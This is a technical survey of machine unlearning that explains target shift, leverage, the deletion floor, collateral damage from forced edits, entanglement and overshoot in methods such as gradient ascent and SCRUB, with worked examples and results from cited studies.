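Even retraining can lower test accuracy, because the model learns from less data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021), in *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, give this as one of two reasons why removal and test accuracy conflict. The other, which unlike the first is a fault of the method, is that approximate unlearning may also erase some of what the model learned from the retained data. They found that the trade-offs were much stronger for certain worst-case choices of deleted data than for random ones.

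Feldman and Zhang measured the unavoidable drop in test accuracy on ImageNet. When they retrained without the images whose memorisation scores were at least 0.3, about a third of the training data, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though many looked like outliers or had wrong labels. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy and add nothing the others don't already supply.

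These losses are small for such large deletions. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images, so removing the memorised third deleted about 410,000 images and lost about 1,700 correct answers, or roughly one for every 240 deletions. Exact removal of a single forget point therefore lowers test accuracy, on average, by far too little to detect.

Removing the least memorised images can reduce test accuracy even less. When Tang and Khanna retrained without the 60,000 lowest-scoring ImageNet images, test accuracy went from 75.04 to 75.02 per cent. On CIFAR-100, however, removing the 3,000 lowest-scoring images lowered it from 77.23 to 75.81 per cent. Tang and Khanna give no spread for these figures, but test accuracy in Feldman and Zhang's runs with the same type of network had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. A low memorisation score means that removing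 an example has little effect on the model's prediction for that example, but removing many such examples together may still affect its predictions for others.

Averages also hide the concentrated effect of a few deletions. Feldman and Zhang define a training image's influence on a test image in the same way as its memorisation score, except that they measure the change in the chance of labelling the test image correctly. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs with the same label in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair.

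They then retrained without the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. On the 888 affected test images, which resembled deleted training images, it fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall.

Some of this effect comes from how the datasets were built. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. But more than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different series.

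Lower accuracy on test images similar to the forget points therefore doesn't prove that an unlearning method is bad. Correctly removing these thousand images lowers the model's accuracy by about 27 points on the test images most similar to them.

### Leverage in linear regression

The target shift has a simple formula for ridge regression, but not for a neural network. Ridge regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of an input's features, choosing the weights that minimise the squared errors on the training data plus a penalty on large weights. In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) use the formula to distinguish how well a model fits a point from how much it depends on that point.

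Let y be the forget point's label, f the fitted value (the model's prediction with the point in the training data) and p the prediction after retraining without it. The leverage h measures how strongly a point determines its own fitted value. If the label rose by 1 and all the other data stayed the same, the fitted value would rise by h. In matrix notation,

h = aᵀ(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹a

where a holds the point's features, each row of A holds the features of one training point, I is the identity matrix and α is the strength of the penalty. With a positive penalty, h is always below 1.

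Polat and colleagues derive their result with matrix algebra, but a short thought experiment leads to the same place. Take the retrained model and put the forget point back into the training data with the label p instead of y. The model already predicts p there, so the extra point adds no error and the retrained weights are still the best ones. With the label p, then, the fitted value is p. Now change the label from p to y. By the definition of leverage, the fitted value moves by h(y − p), so

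f = p + h(y − p)

Subtracting y from both sides and rearranging gives

p − y = (f − y)/(1 − h)

The residual is the difference between a prediction and its label. The retrained residual is therefore the original residual divided by 1 minus the leverage. Polat and colleagues minimise the average squared error instead of the total, so deleting a row also slightly changes the penalty's strength. They correct for this by calculating f and h with the penalty that applies after deletion, and call the result the adjusted residual. The following example ignores this small correction.

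Suppose the label is 1 and the original model predicts 0.95, a residual of −0.05.

| Leverage | Retrained residual | Retrained prediction | Target shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.056 | 0.944 | −0.006 |
| 0.5 | −0.100 | 0.900 | −0.050 |
| 0.9 | −0.500 | 0.500 | −0.450 |

The original model has the same prediction and loss in all three rows. But correct removal would barely move the prediction in the first row and would move it halfway to zero in the last. An evaluator who sees only the original model's output can't tell which row applies.

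High leverage is uncommon when there is plenty of data. The leverages of all the training points add up to no more than the number of weights, so their average is at most the number of weights divided by the number of points. Polat and colleagues also prove a more general limit for models whose loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. With n training points, removing one can change the prediction on it by at most

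2GL/(μn)

where G limits the slope of any single example's loss, L limits how fast predictions change with the weights, and μ is the minimum curvature. Doubling the amount of training data halves this limit.

Leverage depends on the other data as well as on the forget point, and so does the target shift in general. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that two datasets can produce exactly the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. One of their examples is a classifier whose threshold is halfway between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one.

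Suppose the largest negative example is at 0 and the smallest positive one is at 2, so the threshold, midway between them, is 1. The developer then deletes the point at 2. If the next positive example is at 3, retraining moves the threshold to 1.5 and the model still labels the deleted point positive. If the next one is at 10, the threshold moves to 5 and the label flips. A method that receives only the trained model and the forget point can't determine which of these results retraining would give.

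The ridge formula is exact only when the features do not depend on the forget point, but training a neural network shapes its features along with its final layer. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed, and trained 4,000 new final layers on random 70 per cent subsets. Only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks, because the fixed features already reflected the images left out of the final layers' training. Applying the formula to a trained network's last layer would therefore greatly understate many target shifts, so deep networks need other ways of estimating the target.

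### The deletion floor

The retrained model's accuracy on a deleted point is different from how far its prediction moved. Polat and colleagues define the deletion floor, Φ, as the expected loss on the deleted point after retraining without it. Ridge regression involves no randomness, so with squared error the floor is the square of the retrained model's residual on that point. The name is slightly misleading because a model's loss can be below the floor, and the original model's often is.

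*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) drew a similar distinction for language models two years earlier. It defines an example's memorisation as the change in the log of its average probability when the forget set is left out, and its difficulty as its expected loss under the retrained model. Memorisation corresponds to the target shift and difficulty to the deletion floor.

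The floor is low when a similar example (a neighbour) remains in the training data. The retrained model's error on the forget point can't exceed the sum of its error on the neighbour, the difference between its predictions for the two inputs, and the difference between their labels. If these are at most 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, the error is at most 0.06 and the floor, in squared error, is at most 0.0036. The bound holds only if these limits apply to practically every model that retraining could produce.

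Polat and colleagues tested the effect of neighbours on artificial data made up of 90 families of similar points and 160 isolated points. They deleted one family member, retrained a ridge regression and divided the floor by the original model's average test error. Over 300 generated datasets, the median ratio was 0.326 when the deleted point had been the only member of its family and 0.041, about an eighth as much, when one relative remained. Further relatives lowered it less, to 0.020 with 15 remaining. Because every family grew together, the dataset also grew from 250 points to 1,600, so some of the later drop may come from having more data. But giving every family its first relative added only 90 points, and the floor for isolated points stayed higher throughout.

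Results were weaker on real data. Polat and colleagues used 44,344 crystal structures from the Materials Project, a public database, to predict formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements. They built a score from the three parts of the neighbour bound, estimating the first two from the original model. In their larger ridge model, the median floor relative to test error was 0.06 for the third of requests with the lowest scores and 0.30 for the third with the highest. But the rank correlation was only 0.26, so the score is a poor guide to any individual request.

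They also retrained a neural network from scratch 200 times, leaving out a different crystal each time. The loss on the missing crystal barely correlated with the distance to its nearest neighbour (0.04) and correlated modestly with the difference between their labels (0.21). A neighbour seems to help only if its label is similar, and crystals that were close in the chosen features did not always have similar labels.

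The Materials Project data also show that a lower floor can go with a larger target shift. Polat and colleagues compared two ridge models on the same 200 deletion requests, one with 2,048 features and the other with 8,192 features and a weaker penalty.

| | 2,048 features | 8,192 features |
|---|---|---|
| Median floor, (eV/atom)² | 0.0324 | 0.0118 |
| Median change in prediction, eV/atom | 0.0050 | 0.0152 |

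The larger model had the lower floor on 132 requests, meaning it predicted the deleted crystal more accurately after retraining. Its prediction changed more than the smaller model's on 172 requests. On 104 requests, it was more accurate even though its prediction had changed more.

This can happen because, in the ridge formula f = p + h(y − p), the target shift is the leverage h multiplied by the retrained model's error. The larger model's typical error was about 40 per cent smaller, but its leverage was several times higher. Dividing the median change by the square root of the median floor gives a leverage of roughly 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger. These are plausible, because with 35,476 training crystals the average leverage can't exceed 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger. The experiment changed the number of features and the penalty together, so it cannot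 separate their effects.

Good accuracy on a forget point after unlearning therefore does not show an evaluator whether the target shift is large or tiny. The prediction can be accurate whether it has barely moved or moved a long way.

### Demanding a visible change

An evaluator might still insist on a high loss on the forget point as visible evidence of removal. Polat and colleagues calculate how much this demand weakens the guarantee of (ε, δ)-unlearning, which limits how far the distribution of unlearned models can differ from that of retrained ones. If the loss always lies between 0 and B, a method that meets the guarantee must satisfy both

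expected loss ≤ e^ε · Φ + δB

expected loss ≤ B − e^(−ε) · (B − Φ − δB)

The first limit follows from the definition of the guarantee. For any level t, the probability that the unlearned model's loss exceeds t is at most e^ε times the same probability for the retrained model, plus δ. Integrating both sides over t from 0 to B turns the probabilities into expected losses. Applying the same argument to B minus the loss gives the second limit.

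Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, the floor is 0.1 and δ = 0. The expected loss can reach 0.5 under the first limit only if e^ε × 0.1 is at least 0.5, which means ε must be at least log 5, or about 1.61. The second limit requires an ε of only 0.59, so ε must be at least 1.61 to meet both. At that value, unlearning can be five times as likely as retraining to produce some kinds of model. Under a strict guarantee of ε = 0.1, the expected loss could not rise above about 0.11.

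The demand becomes more extreme when retraining would hardly change the predictions. After Li and colleagues' patch, the model mislabelled 98 per cent of 300 forgotten MNIST digits, compared with 1.33 per cent after retraining, if the original model had labelled them all correctly. If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, the ratio of the average losses is about 74, so ε must be at least 4.3. A positive δ would allow a smaller ε, but δ would have to be about 0.97 to cover the gap on its own, and a δ that large guarantees almost nothing.

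A loss far above the floor rules out a strong guarantee, but a loss equal to the floor does not establish one, because the models' predictions could still differ on every other input.

Polat and colleagues also ran several approximate methods on the 200 crystal requests, using the smaller ridge model. The table gives the median percentage by which the loss on the deleted crystal lay above or below its floor, and the median percentage rise in test error compared with the original model. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget point with ordinary training on the retain set. The SCRUB-style method alternates gradient ascent with steps that keep the model accurate on the retain set and its predictions there close to those of the original model.

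| Method | Loss on forget point, compared with floor | Rise in test error |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No change to the model | −6.8% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | −7.0% | 0.0% |
| Newton-style influence update | −6.6% | 0.0% |
| Random labelling | −7.2% | 0.0% |
| SCRUB-style | +14.1% | 0.1% |
| NegGrad+ | +64.5% | 1.3% |
| Gradient ascent | +208.1% | 8.3% |

The unchanged model's typical loss was only 7 per cent below the floor, closer than that of any of the three methods that used gradient ascent. Fine-tuning, the influence update and random labelling were about as close, but only because they hardly changed the prediction. Polat and colleagues ran each method at one fixed setting without tuning it, so the table does not rank the methods at their best. Retraining without a single crystal left test error unchanged to the nearest tenth of a per cent, while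 gradient ascent on the same crystal tripled the loss on that crystal, taking it past the floor, and raised test error by 8.3 per cent.

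## How a forced change at one point spreads to test data

A model's predictions all depend on the same weights, so forcing one to change also changes others. In a linear model, a short formula gives the change at any other input. The change is larger when the prediction at the forget point moves further and when the other input is more similar to the forget point. The formula also holds approximately for neural networks when the edit is small.

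### The smallest edit in a linear model

A linear model, such as ridge regression, outputs the inner product w·x, where x is the vector of input features and w is the vector of weights. An edit adds a vector Δ to the weights, which changes the output on x by Δ·x.

Let x_f be the forget point and D the desired change in its output, which is negative if the output should fall. Many edits would produce this change, and two steps give the smallest one.

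1. Split Δ into a part parallel to x_f and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles has no effect on the output at x_f and only makes the edit longer, so the smallest edit omits it. Δ is therefore a multiple of x_f.
2. Choose the multiple that gives the required change. Since x_f·x_f is the squared length of x_f, this is Δ = D x_f / (x_f·x_f).

At a query point x_q, which can be any other input, the output then changes by

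Δ·x_q = D (x_q·x_f) / (x_f·x_f)

If both vectors have length 1, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the original model outputs 0.95 on the forget point and retraining would lower this to 0.88, but an evaluator who wants visible evidence of removal requires 0.10.

| New output on forget point | Change on forget point | Change at cosine 0.9 | Change at cosine 0.1 |
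|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | −0.07 | −0.063 | −0.007 |
| 0.10 | −0.85 | −0.765 | −0.085 |

Setting the forget point's target to 0.10 instead of 0.88 moves the output for every query about 12 times as far. If the model assigns a label whenever the output is above 0.5, a query at cosine 0.9 that also started at 0.95 falls to 0.185 and loses its correct label. With the target of 0.88, it falls only to 0.887.

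Gradient ascent on a single point produces this kind of edit. With squared error, the gradient at the forget point is always a multiple of x_f, so the weights move only along the direction of x_f. Dolgova and Stich show that each step multiplies the error on the forget point by the same factor, 1 + 2η(x_f·x_f), where η is the step size. If the label is 1 and the factor is 1.1, the output takes nine steps to fall from 0.95 to 0.88 and about 21 more to reach 0.10.

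Retraining also moves other predictions, but in a different pattern. In least-squares regression, the change at the query divided by the change at the forget point is

x_qᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_f / x_fᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_f

where each row of X is a training point. The denominator is the forget point's leverage. The inverse matrix gives less weight to features that the rest of the data already pin down. For example, take two uncorrelated features whose squared values add up to 100 and 4 over the training data. If the forget point is (0.8, 0.6) and the query is (1, 0), their cosine is 0.8, so the smallest edit moves the query by 80 per cent of the change at the forget point. Retraining moves it by only about 8 per cent, because the query depends entirely on the well-determined feature. An edit can therefore match the target shift exactly and still change other predictions far too much.

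### Holding the retained points fixed

One remedy is to allow only edits that leave the output on every retained point unchanged. Δ must then be at right angles to all of them. Let u be the part of x_f that is at right angles to every retained point, or what remains of x_f after subtracting the closest combination of retained points. By the same argument as before, the smallest edit is

Δ = D u / (u·u)

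and it changes the output on a query by D (x_q·u) / (u·u).

If x_f is a linear combination of retained points, u is zero and the prediction on the forget point cannot change unless a retained prediction changes too. This is usual in regression with many more points than features. When u is short but not zero, an edit that keeps the retained predictions fixed is possible but large, because its length is the size of D divided by the length of u. If the forget point has length 1 and u has length 0.2, the edit is five times as long as it would be without that constraint.

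Suppose a model has three features, and the third is zero in every retained point while the other two vary freely. The forget point is (0.98, 0, 0.2), which has a length of about 1. Only the third weight can change without affecting any retained prediction. If that weight starts at 0.35, it contributes 0.07 to the forget point's output of 0.95.

Retraining changes the same weight. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, consider models that can fit the retained data exactly in many ways, and define retraining as choosing the simplest fit. For linear models, where the simplest fit is the one with the smallest weights, they prove that the correct edit is at right angles to every retained point. Here, retraining sets the third weight to zero because the retained data can be fit without it, and the output on the forget point falls to 0.88.

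| | Retraining | Forcing the output to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Third weight after the edit | 0 | −3.90 |
| Change on retained points | 0 | 0 |
| Change on the forget point | −0.07 | −0.85 |
| Change on a test point with third feature 0.1 | −0.035 | −0.425 |
| Change on a test point with third feature 0.3 | −0.105 | −1.275 |

The forced edit is in the right direction but 12 times too large. The prediction changes more on the test point with the larger third feature than on the forget point. Overall similarity to the forget point no longer predicts the damage, because a test point at (1, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.98 with the forget point and its prediction does not change.

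However large this edit becomes, it doesn't change accuracy on the retain set, but it can lower test accuracy. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so the weights can change in many directions without affecting predictions on the retain set. Similarly, repair training on the retain set can restore accuracy there without restoring test accuracy, as the gap between the two in Amnesiac unlearning suggested.

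### From linear models to neural networks

A small edit Δ to a network's weights changes its output on x by approximately ∇f(x)·Δ, where the gradient ∇f(x) lists how quickly the output responds to each weight. The formulas above assume that the output is an inner product of weights and inputs, but they hold approximately for networks if gradients replace inputs. Changing the output on one input also changes the output on another when both outputs respond to changes in the same weights.

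Researchers usually write this in terms of losses. If g_F is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_D the gradient on some other data, one step of gradient ascent raises the loss on the other data by about

η (g_F·g_D)

*Confess What You Know* (2026) derives this for language models, and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) uses a similar inner product to estimate how an unlearning objective affects performance. When the inner product is positive, forgetting harms performance on the other data. According to *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), the inner product between forget and retain gradients also determines the minimum loss of retained performance for a given amount of forgetting. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) breaks a weight update into directions and proves that, in those where the two gradients strongly conflict, any sufficiently small update that helps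 one objective must harm the other.

*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) takes a small sample of retained examples and removes from each unlearning step any part that overlaps with their individual gradients. This protects those examples to first order, but it has no direct effect on test points whose gradients lie outside the span of the sampled gradients.

All of these results apply to small steps. Gradients change as the weights move, so an edit at right angles to the original gradients can still disturb retained predictions if it is large enough. A forget point with a short free part needs such a large edit. Block and colleagues therefore penalize the edit's size and alternate edits with ordinary training on the retain set.

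The loss version is also limited when a model fits its training data perfectly, because the gradient of the loss is then zero on every training point. Block and colleagues prove that methods based on these gradients then leave the model unchanged, apart from any random noise they add. Classifiers rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, but on a point that the model labels with near certainty, gradient ascent starts slowly and speeds up as the prediction gets worse.

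Inputs that look very different can also share gradients. Block and colleagues trained a small network on points from a sine curve and on forget points at a height of 1.5. Correct removal should restore the sine curve. They measured the largest gap between the network's output and the curve for inputs between −15 and 15. With gradient ascent, the median gap over 20 trials was 3.56 after 10 passes, 27.7 after 100 and 1,700 after 1,000. The output moved away from the curve even in regions unrelated to the forget points. Their method, which uses the right-angle constraint, had a median gap of 0.84 after 1,000 passes. Similarity between raw inputs therefore predicts poorly where the damage will be, and researchers usually measure similarity between representations instead.

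### Gradient ascent and random labels compared with retraining

Dolgova and Stich use retraining as the reference, so they count a changed prediction as damage only if retraining would have preserved it. For gradient ascent on one point in linear regression, they prove that the expected squared error on a retained point exceeds the retrained model's by

(x_q·x_f)² · c · σ²

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training points. σ² is the variance of the random noise in the labels, and c depends on the forget point and on the number and size of the steps, but not on the query. The square appears because the query's error changes in proportion to the inner product and the loss squares that error. For vectors of length 1, the excess is 81 times as large at cosine 0.9 as at cosine 0.1. It also grows with the square of the change at the forget point, so a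 shift of 0.85 adds about 147 times as much error to any given query as a shift of 0.07.

Their result for random labelling concerns logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, with a score of 0 giving 0.5 and higher scores giving higher probabilities. They assume that there are at least as many features as training points, and that the original and retrained models give identical scores on the retained points, so any change unlearning makes to those scores is an error. With one forget point x_f and no weight decay (a steady pull of all the weights towards zero), the error at a retained point x_q is the change in the forget point's score multiplied by (x_q·x_f)/(x_f·x_f), as in the linear model.

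Suppose the original model gives the forget point and two retained points a probability of 0.95, a score of 2.94. Random labelling pushes the forget point to 0.5. A retained point whose cosine with the forget point is 0.9 falls to 0.57, while one with a cosine of 0.1 falls only to 0.93. For larger forget sets, the effect on a query depends on how much of it lies in the span of the forget points.

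Running random labelling for longer does not help. With weight decay, the expected scores on all inputs approach zero, so they end up favouring neither label.

Many methods therefore combine random labels with training on the retain set. Dolgova and Stich prove that, for this combination, if weight decay is vanishingly small and training runs to convergence, the model's average scores match the retrained model's on every retained training point. The scores need not match on test points. A test point can be written as a combination of retained points plus v times the forget point. If retraining would give the forget point a score of s, random labels hold that score at zero instead, so the test point's score is off by −v × s. For example, if s is 2 and v is 0.5, a test point that should have a probability of 0.88 gets 0.73.

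More training on the retain set cannot correct this error, because all the retained scores are already right. The error comes from giving the forget point the wrong target. The proposed remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, therefore replaces the random labels with predictions from a small model trained on similar retained examples.

An experiment on MNIST tested whether damage concentrates near the forget set. The forget set was every 9, and the model was unlearned with either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labelling, with no repair training. Over ten repeats, digits whose representations were closer to those of the 9s lost more accuracy relative to retraining, though this trend is based on only nine digits. A large change on the forget set was correct here because a whole class had been deleted, but the methods also harmed similar digits.

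Their CIFAR-100 experiment is a harder test because it deleted only half of the couch images, and the model should still recognise the other half. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Test couches | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
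| Influence-function update | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |
| Random labelling | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 | 67.6 |

Retraining produced a 52-point accuracy gap between the retained and deleted couches. Gradient ascent left both groups at about the same accuracy, which was too high for the deleted half and too low for the retained half. The influence-function update had almost the same effect.

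Random labelling's accuracy on test couches is close to the retrained model's, but it also left accuracy on the deleted couches 26 points too high. More complete forgetting would probably have lowered accuracy on test couches further. Random labelling also lost about four points over all test images, but this may have little to do with spreading from the forget set, because plain fine-tuning, which never trains on the forget set, lost slightly more.

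With 90 per cent of the couches deleted, the model updated with influence functions had 19.2 per cent accuracy on the deleted images, close to the retrained model's 17.2 per cent. But its accuracy on the retained couches was only 17.6 per cent, compared with 98.8 per cent after retraining. Its accuracy across all retained images was still 97.8 per cent, because only 50 of the 49,550 were couches.

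Dolgova and Stich also grouped images by the cosine similarity between their representations and the average representation of the deleted couches. The competing methods differed from retraining most on the images closest to that average, in both the retained and the test data, and the effect was stronger with 90 per cent of the couches deleted. They report the same pattern for five other CIFAR-100 classes and for a different type of network trained on photographs of house numbers.

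### Entanglement between the forget set and the retain set

Researchers call the forget and retain sets entangled when a model represents them in similar ways. Zhao and colleagues proposed a score for entanglement in 2024. They calculate the average squared distance of each set's examples from that set's centre, add the two averages, and divide the sum by the average squared distance of the two centres from the centre of all the data. A high score means that the sets are widely spread relative to the distance between their centres.

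They built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores (about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10). Every method they tested matched retraining less closely on the highly entangled sets than on the least entangled ones. Random labelling and SalUn, a variant that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, did especially badly. The researchers suggest that teaching the model a wrong label for one image also teaches it that label for retained images nearby, as the linear formula would predict.

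However, they chose these forget sets by distance from the centre of the data, so the images may also have differed in other ways, such as how typical they were. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, ran a cleaner test by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia. For a share of the training that ranged from none to all of it, biology articles could update only a small reserved group of weights, and the other weights learned from some of the remaining articles without using the reserved group. The longer this phase lasted, the more separately the model represented biology.

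They then used three methods to remove biology and compared the models at the same amount of forgetting. With a form of gradient ascent, the loss on held-out articles about other subjects rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. The ratio was the same for a method that scrambles the model's internal representations of biology text. For a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the ratio was only about 1.3 and the error bars overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed other properties of the models, but their experiment rules out differences in the data or the method as the explanation.

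Entanglement can greatly reduce accuracy on a small group with little effect on the average. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad labels, such as "fish", and tried to make it forget aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish stayed in the retain set. The DELETE method reduced accuracy to zero on the forgotten images and kept it at 98.4 per cent on retained images of other things, but accuracy on the retained fish fell from 100 to 3.6 per cent. These fish make up only 4 per cent of the retain set, so accuracy over the whole set would still be about 94.5 per cent.

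Cheng and colleagues' method avoids most of this damage. It first raises the loss on the forget set while protecting unrelated images, then repairs the retained fish with steps meant to leave the forget set's loss unchanged. Accuracy on the retained fish ended at 98.2 per cent, and accuracy on the forgotten fish stayed at zero. But accuracy on unrelated images fell by 1.6 points in the training data and 4.2 points in the test data, so accuracy on the retained fish again understated the damage.

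An earlier version of the repair step held only the average loss on the forget set constant. Some forgotten images became easy to recognise again while the loss on others rose to compensate, and accuracy on the forget set climbed to 18.9 per cent. Preventing this lowered test accuracy on aquarium fish from 14.3 to 2.3 per cent, but it also lowered test accuracy on the other fish from 87.0 to 78.2 per cent. Cheng and colleagues aimed for as much forgetting as possible and did not compare their models with a retrained one. A retrained model would probably still call many aquarium fish "fish", so some of the conflict between forgetting aquarium fish and recognising other fish comes from the goal they chose.

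### Memorisation as a separate cause of difficulty

Zhao and colleagues also compared forget sets with low, medium and high memorisation scores. Most methods matched retraining best on the least memorised images, where even the unedited model matched it well. Random labelling and SalUn showed the opposite trend because they lowered accuracy sharply on every forget set. The drop was about right for highly memorised images but much too large for images a retrained model would still recognise.

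The constrained linear model suggests why this harshness would hurt test accuracy. A combination of retained points can almost reproduce a little-memorised point, so its free part u is short. Retraining therefore barely changes the prediction, and forcing it to change takes a very large edit. Memorisation is not simply the same as entanglement, though, because all three of these forget sets had fairly high entanglement scores.

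These experiments used convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) repeated the memorisation work with vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They found the same uneven distribution, with a small share of highly memorised images. On CIFAR-100, the distributions for two transformers closely resembled that of a convolutional network.

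The main difference appeared on CIFAR-10. Each network had its own forget set of 3,000 images, split equally between low, medium and high estimated memorisation. A retrained convolutional network labelled 50.4 per cent of its forget set correctly, while a retrained transformer, ViT-Small, labelled 94.1 per cent of its own correctly. On CIFAR-100, the figures were much closer, at 64.3 and 69.3 per cent. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou attribute the transformers' higher accuracy to their earlier training on ImageNet. The comparison therefore reflects pretraining more than the type of network. If a model already has useful features from other data, deleting a photograph may hardly affect its predictions, and forcing a large change would be a bigger mistake.

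It also leaves less for an unlearning method to do. The benchmark uses a tug-of-war score, which is 1 when a model's accuracy matches the retrained model's on the forget, retain and test data. With a second way of estimating memorisation, the unedited ViT-Small scored 0.89 on CIFAR-10, and the three methods tested raised its score only to 0.92–0.96. On CIFAR-100, the best method raised the score from 0.62 to 0.93.

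Scores in the benchmark were lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou suggest greater entanglement as one reason, but they did not measure it. They also compared the networks' internal representations layer by layer on CIFAR-100. Both retraining and unlearning left the early layers almost unchanged and mainly altered the later ones, which gives some support to analysing unlearning as an edit to the last part of a network. But even when an unlearned model's accuracy closely matched the retrained model's, its representations were not necessarily closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were.

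## Overshoot and the choice of when to stop

Gradient ascent, random labelling and many other methods edit the model in small steps, and the developer has to decide when to stop. Too few steps leave the prediction on a forget point short of the one a retrained model would give, and too many push it past that value, which is overshoot. Other names for these errors are less consistent. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, call a point over-forgotten when the model gives its true label a clearly lower probability than a retrained model would, but *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) uses "over-unlearning" to mean damage to the retained data.

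### How SCRUB works

SCRUB, a method that Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, starts from a copy of the original model. For any input x, let d(x) be the KL divergence between the original model's label probabilities and the copy's. SCRUB adjusts the copy's weights to reduce

α · (average d over the retain set) + γ · (average loss over the retain set) − (average d over the forget set)

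where the developer chooses α and γ. The first two terms keep the copy accurate on the retain set and close to the original there. The minus sign on the third term rewards the copy for moving away from the original on the forget set.

Kurmanji and colleagues found that pursuing all three goals at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between them:

1. It makes one pass through the forget set, increasing d.
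2. It makes one pass through the retain set, reducing d and the loss there.
3. After several rounds, it makes a few more passes through the retain set alone to repair any remaining damage.

KL divergence has no upper limit, so the first step can keep increasing it indefinitely. The basic version of SCRUB stops when the error on the forget set has risen without raising the error on the retain set. That suits a developer who wants the model to stop predicting certain labels because they were biased or wrong. For privacy requests, Kurmanji and colleagues want the error on the forget set to be only as high as a retrained model's.

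### The missing-targets problem

The loss on a forget point should rise until it equals the loss a retrained model would have there, but the developer does not know that value. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem. The value also differs between points, so the right time to stop for one may be wrong for another. Training further on the retain set alone does not avoid the problem, because the model already fits the forget points and this training hardly changes its predictions on them. Retained points can have unknown targets too. Retraining may raise the loss on a retained photograph that resembled the deleted ones, and a repair step that restores the original loss would then make it too low.

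Suppose a forget set contains one typical photograph and one unusual one. We can measure predictions by the log-odds score, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the true label. The original model gives both photographs a score of 5. A retrained model would give the typical one 3 and the unusual one −1. For simplicity, assume that each pass of unlearning lowers both scores by 1.

| Passes | Score | Probability of true label | Distance from target, typical photograph | Distance from target, unusual photograph |
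|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.99 | +2 | +6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0 | +4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 | −2 | +2 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.27 | −4 | 0 |

After four passes, the average score is 1, the same as the retrained model's average, but the typical photograph has overshot by 2 and the unusual one is 2 short.

Georgiev and colleagues observed this pattern when they ran SCRUB on CIFAR-10. For each point, they fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of many retrained models, then calculated how likely the average output of the SCRUB models was under that distribution. This likelihood rises as a prediction approaches its target and falls once it passes the target. Different forget points reached their best match at different times, and for many, further training made the match worse.

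They also trained models directly to match the outputs of retrained models. Points still moved at different speeds, but they rarely overshot, because training pulls back a point that goes too far. A developer does not have those outputs, but the same researchers' Datamodel Matching method estimates them.

### Why overshoot exposes a deleted example

Forgetting too much can expose a deletion, just as forgetting too little can expose that an example was used in training. A model that had never seen a particular photograph of a cat would usually have a moderate loss on it. If the loss is enormous, anyone who checks can guess that the developer deleted that photograph. Membership inference needs only a difference between forgotten and unseen examples, whether the loss on the forgotten ones is higher or lower.

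Kurmanji and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by deleting 100 images of one class. Their attack was a classifier trained to distinguish the deleted images from test images by their losses, for which guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. It reached 65.33 per cent on the original model, 54.00 per cent after retraining and 78.00 per cent after SCRUB. By this measure, SCRUB made the deleted images easier to identify than they were in the original model.

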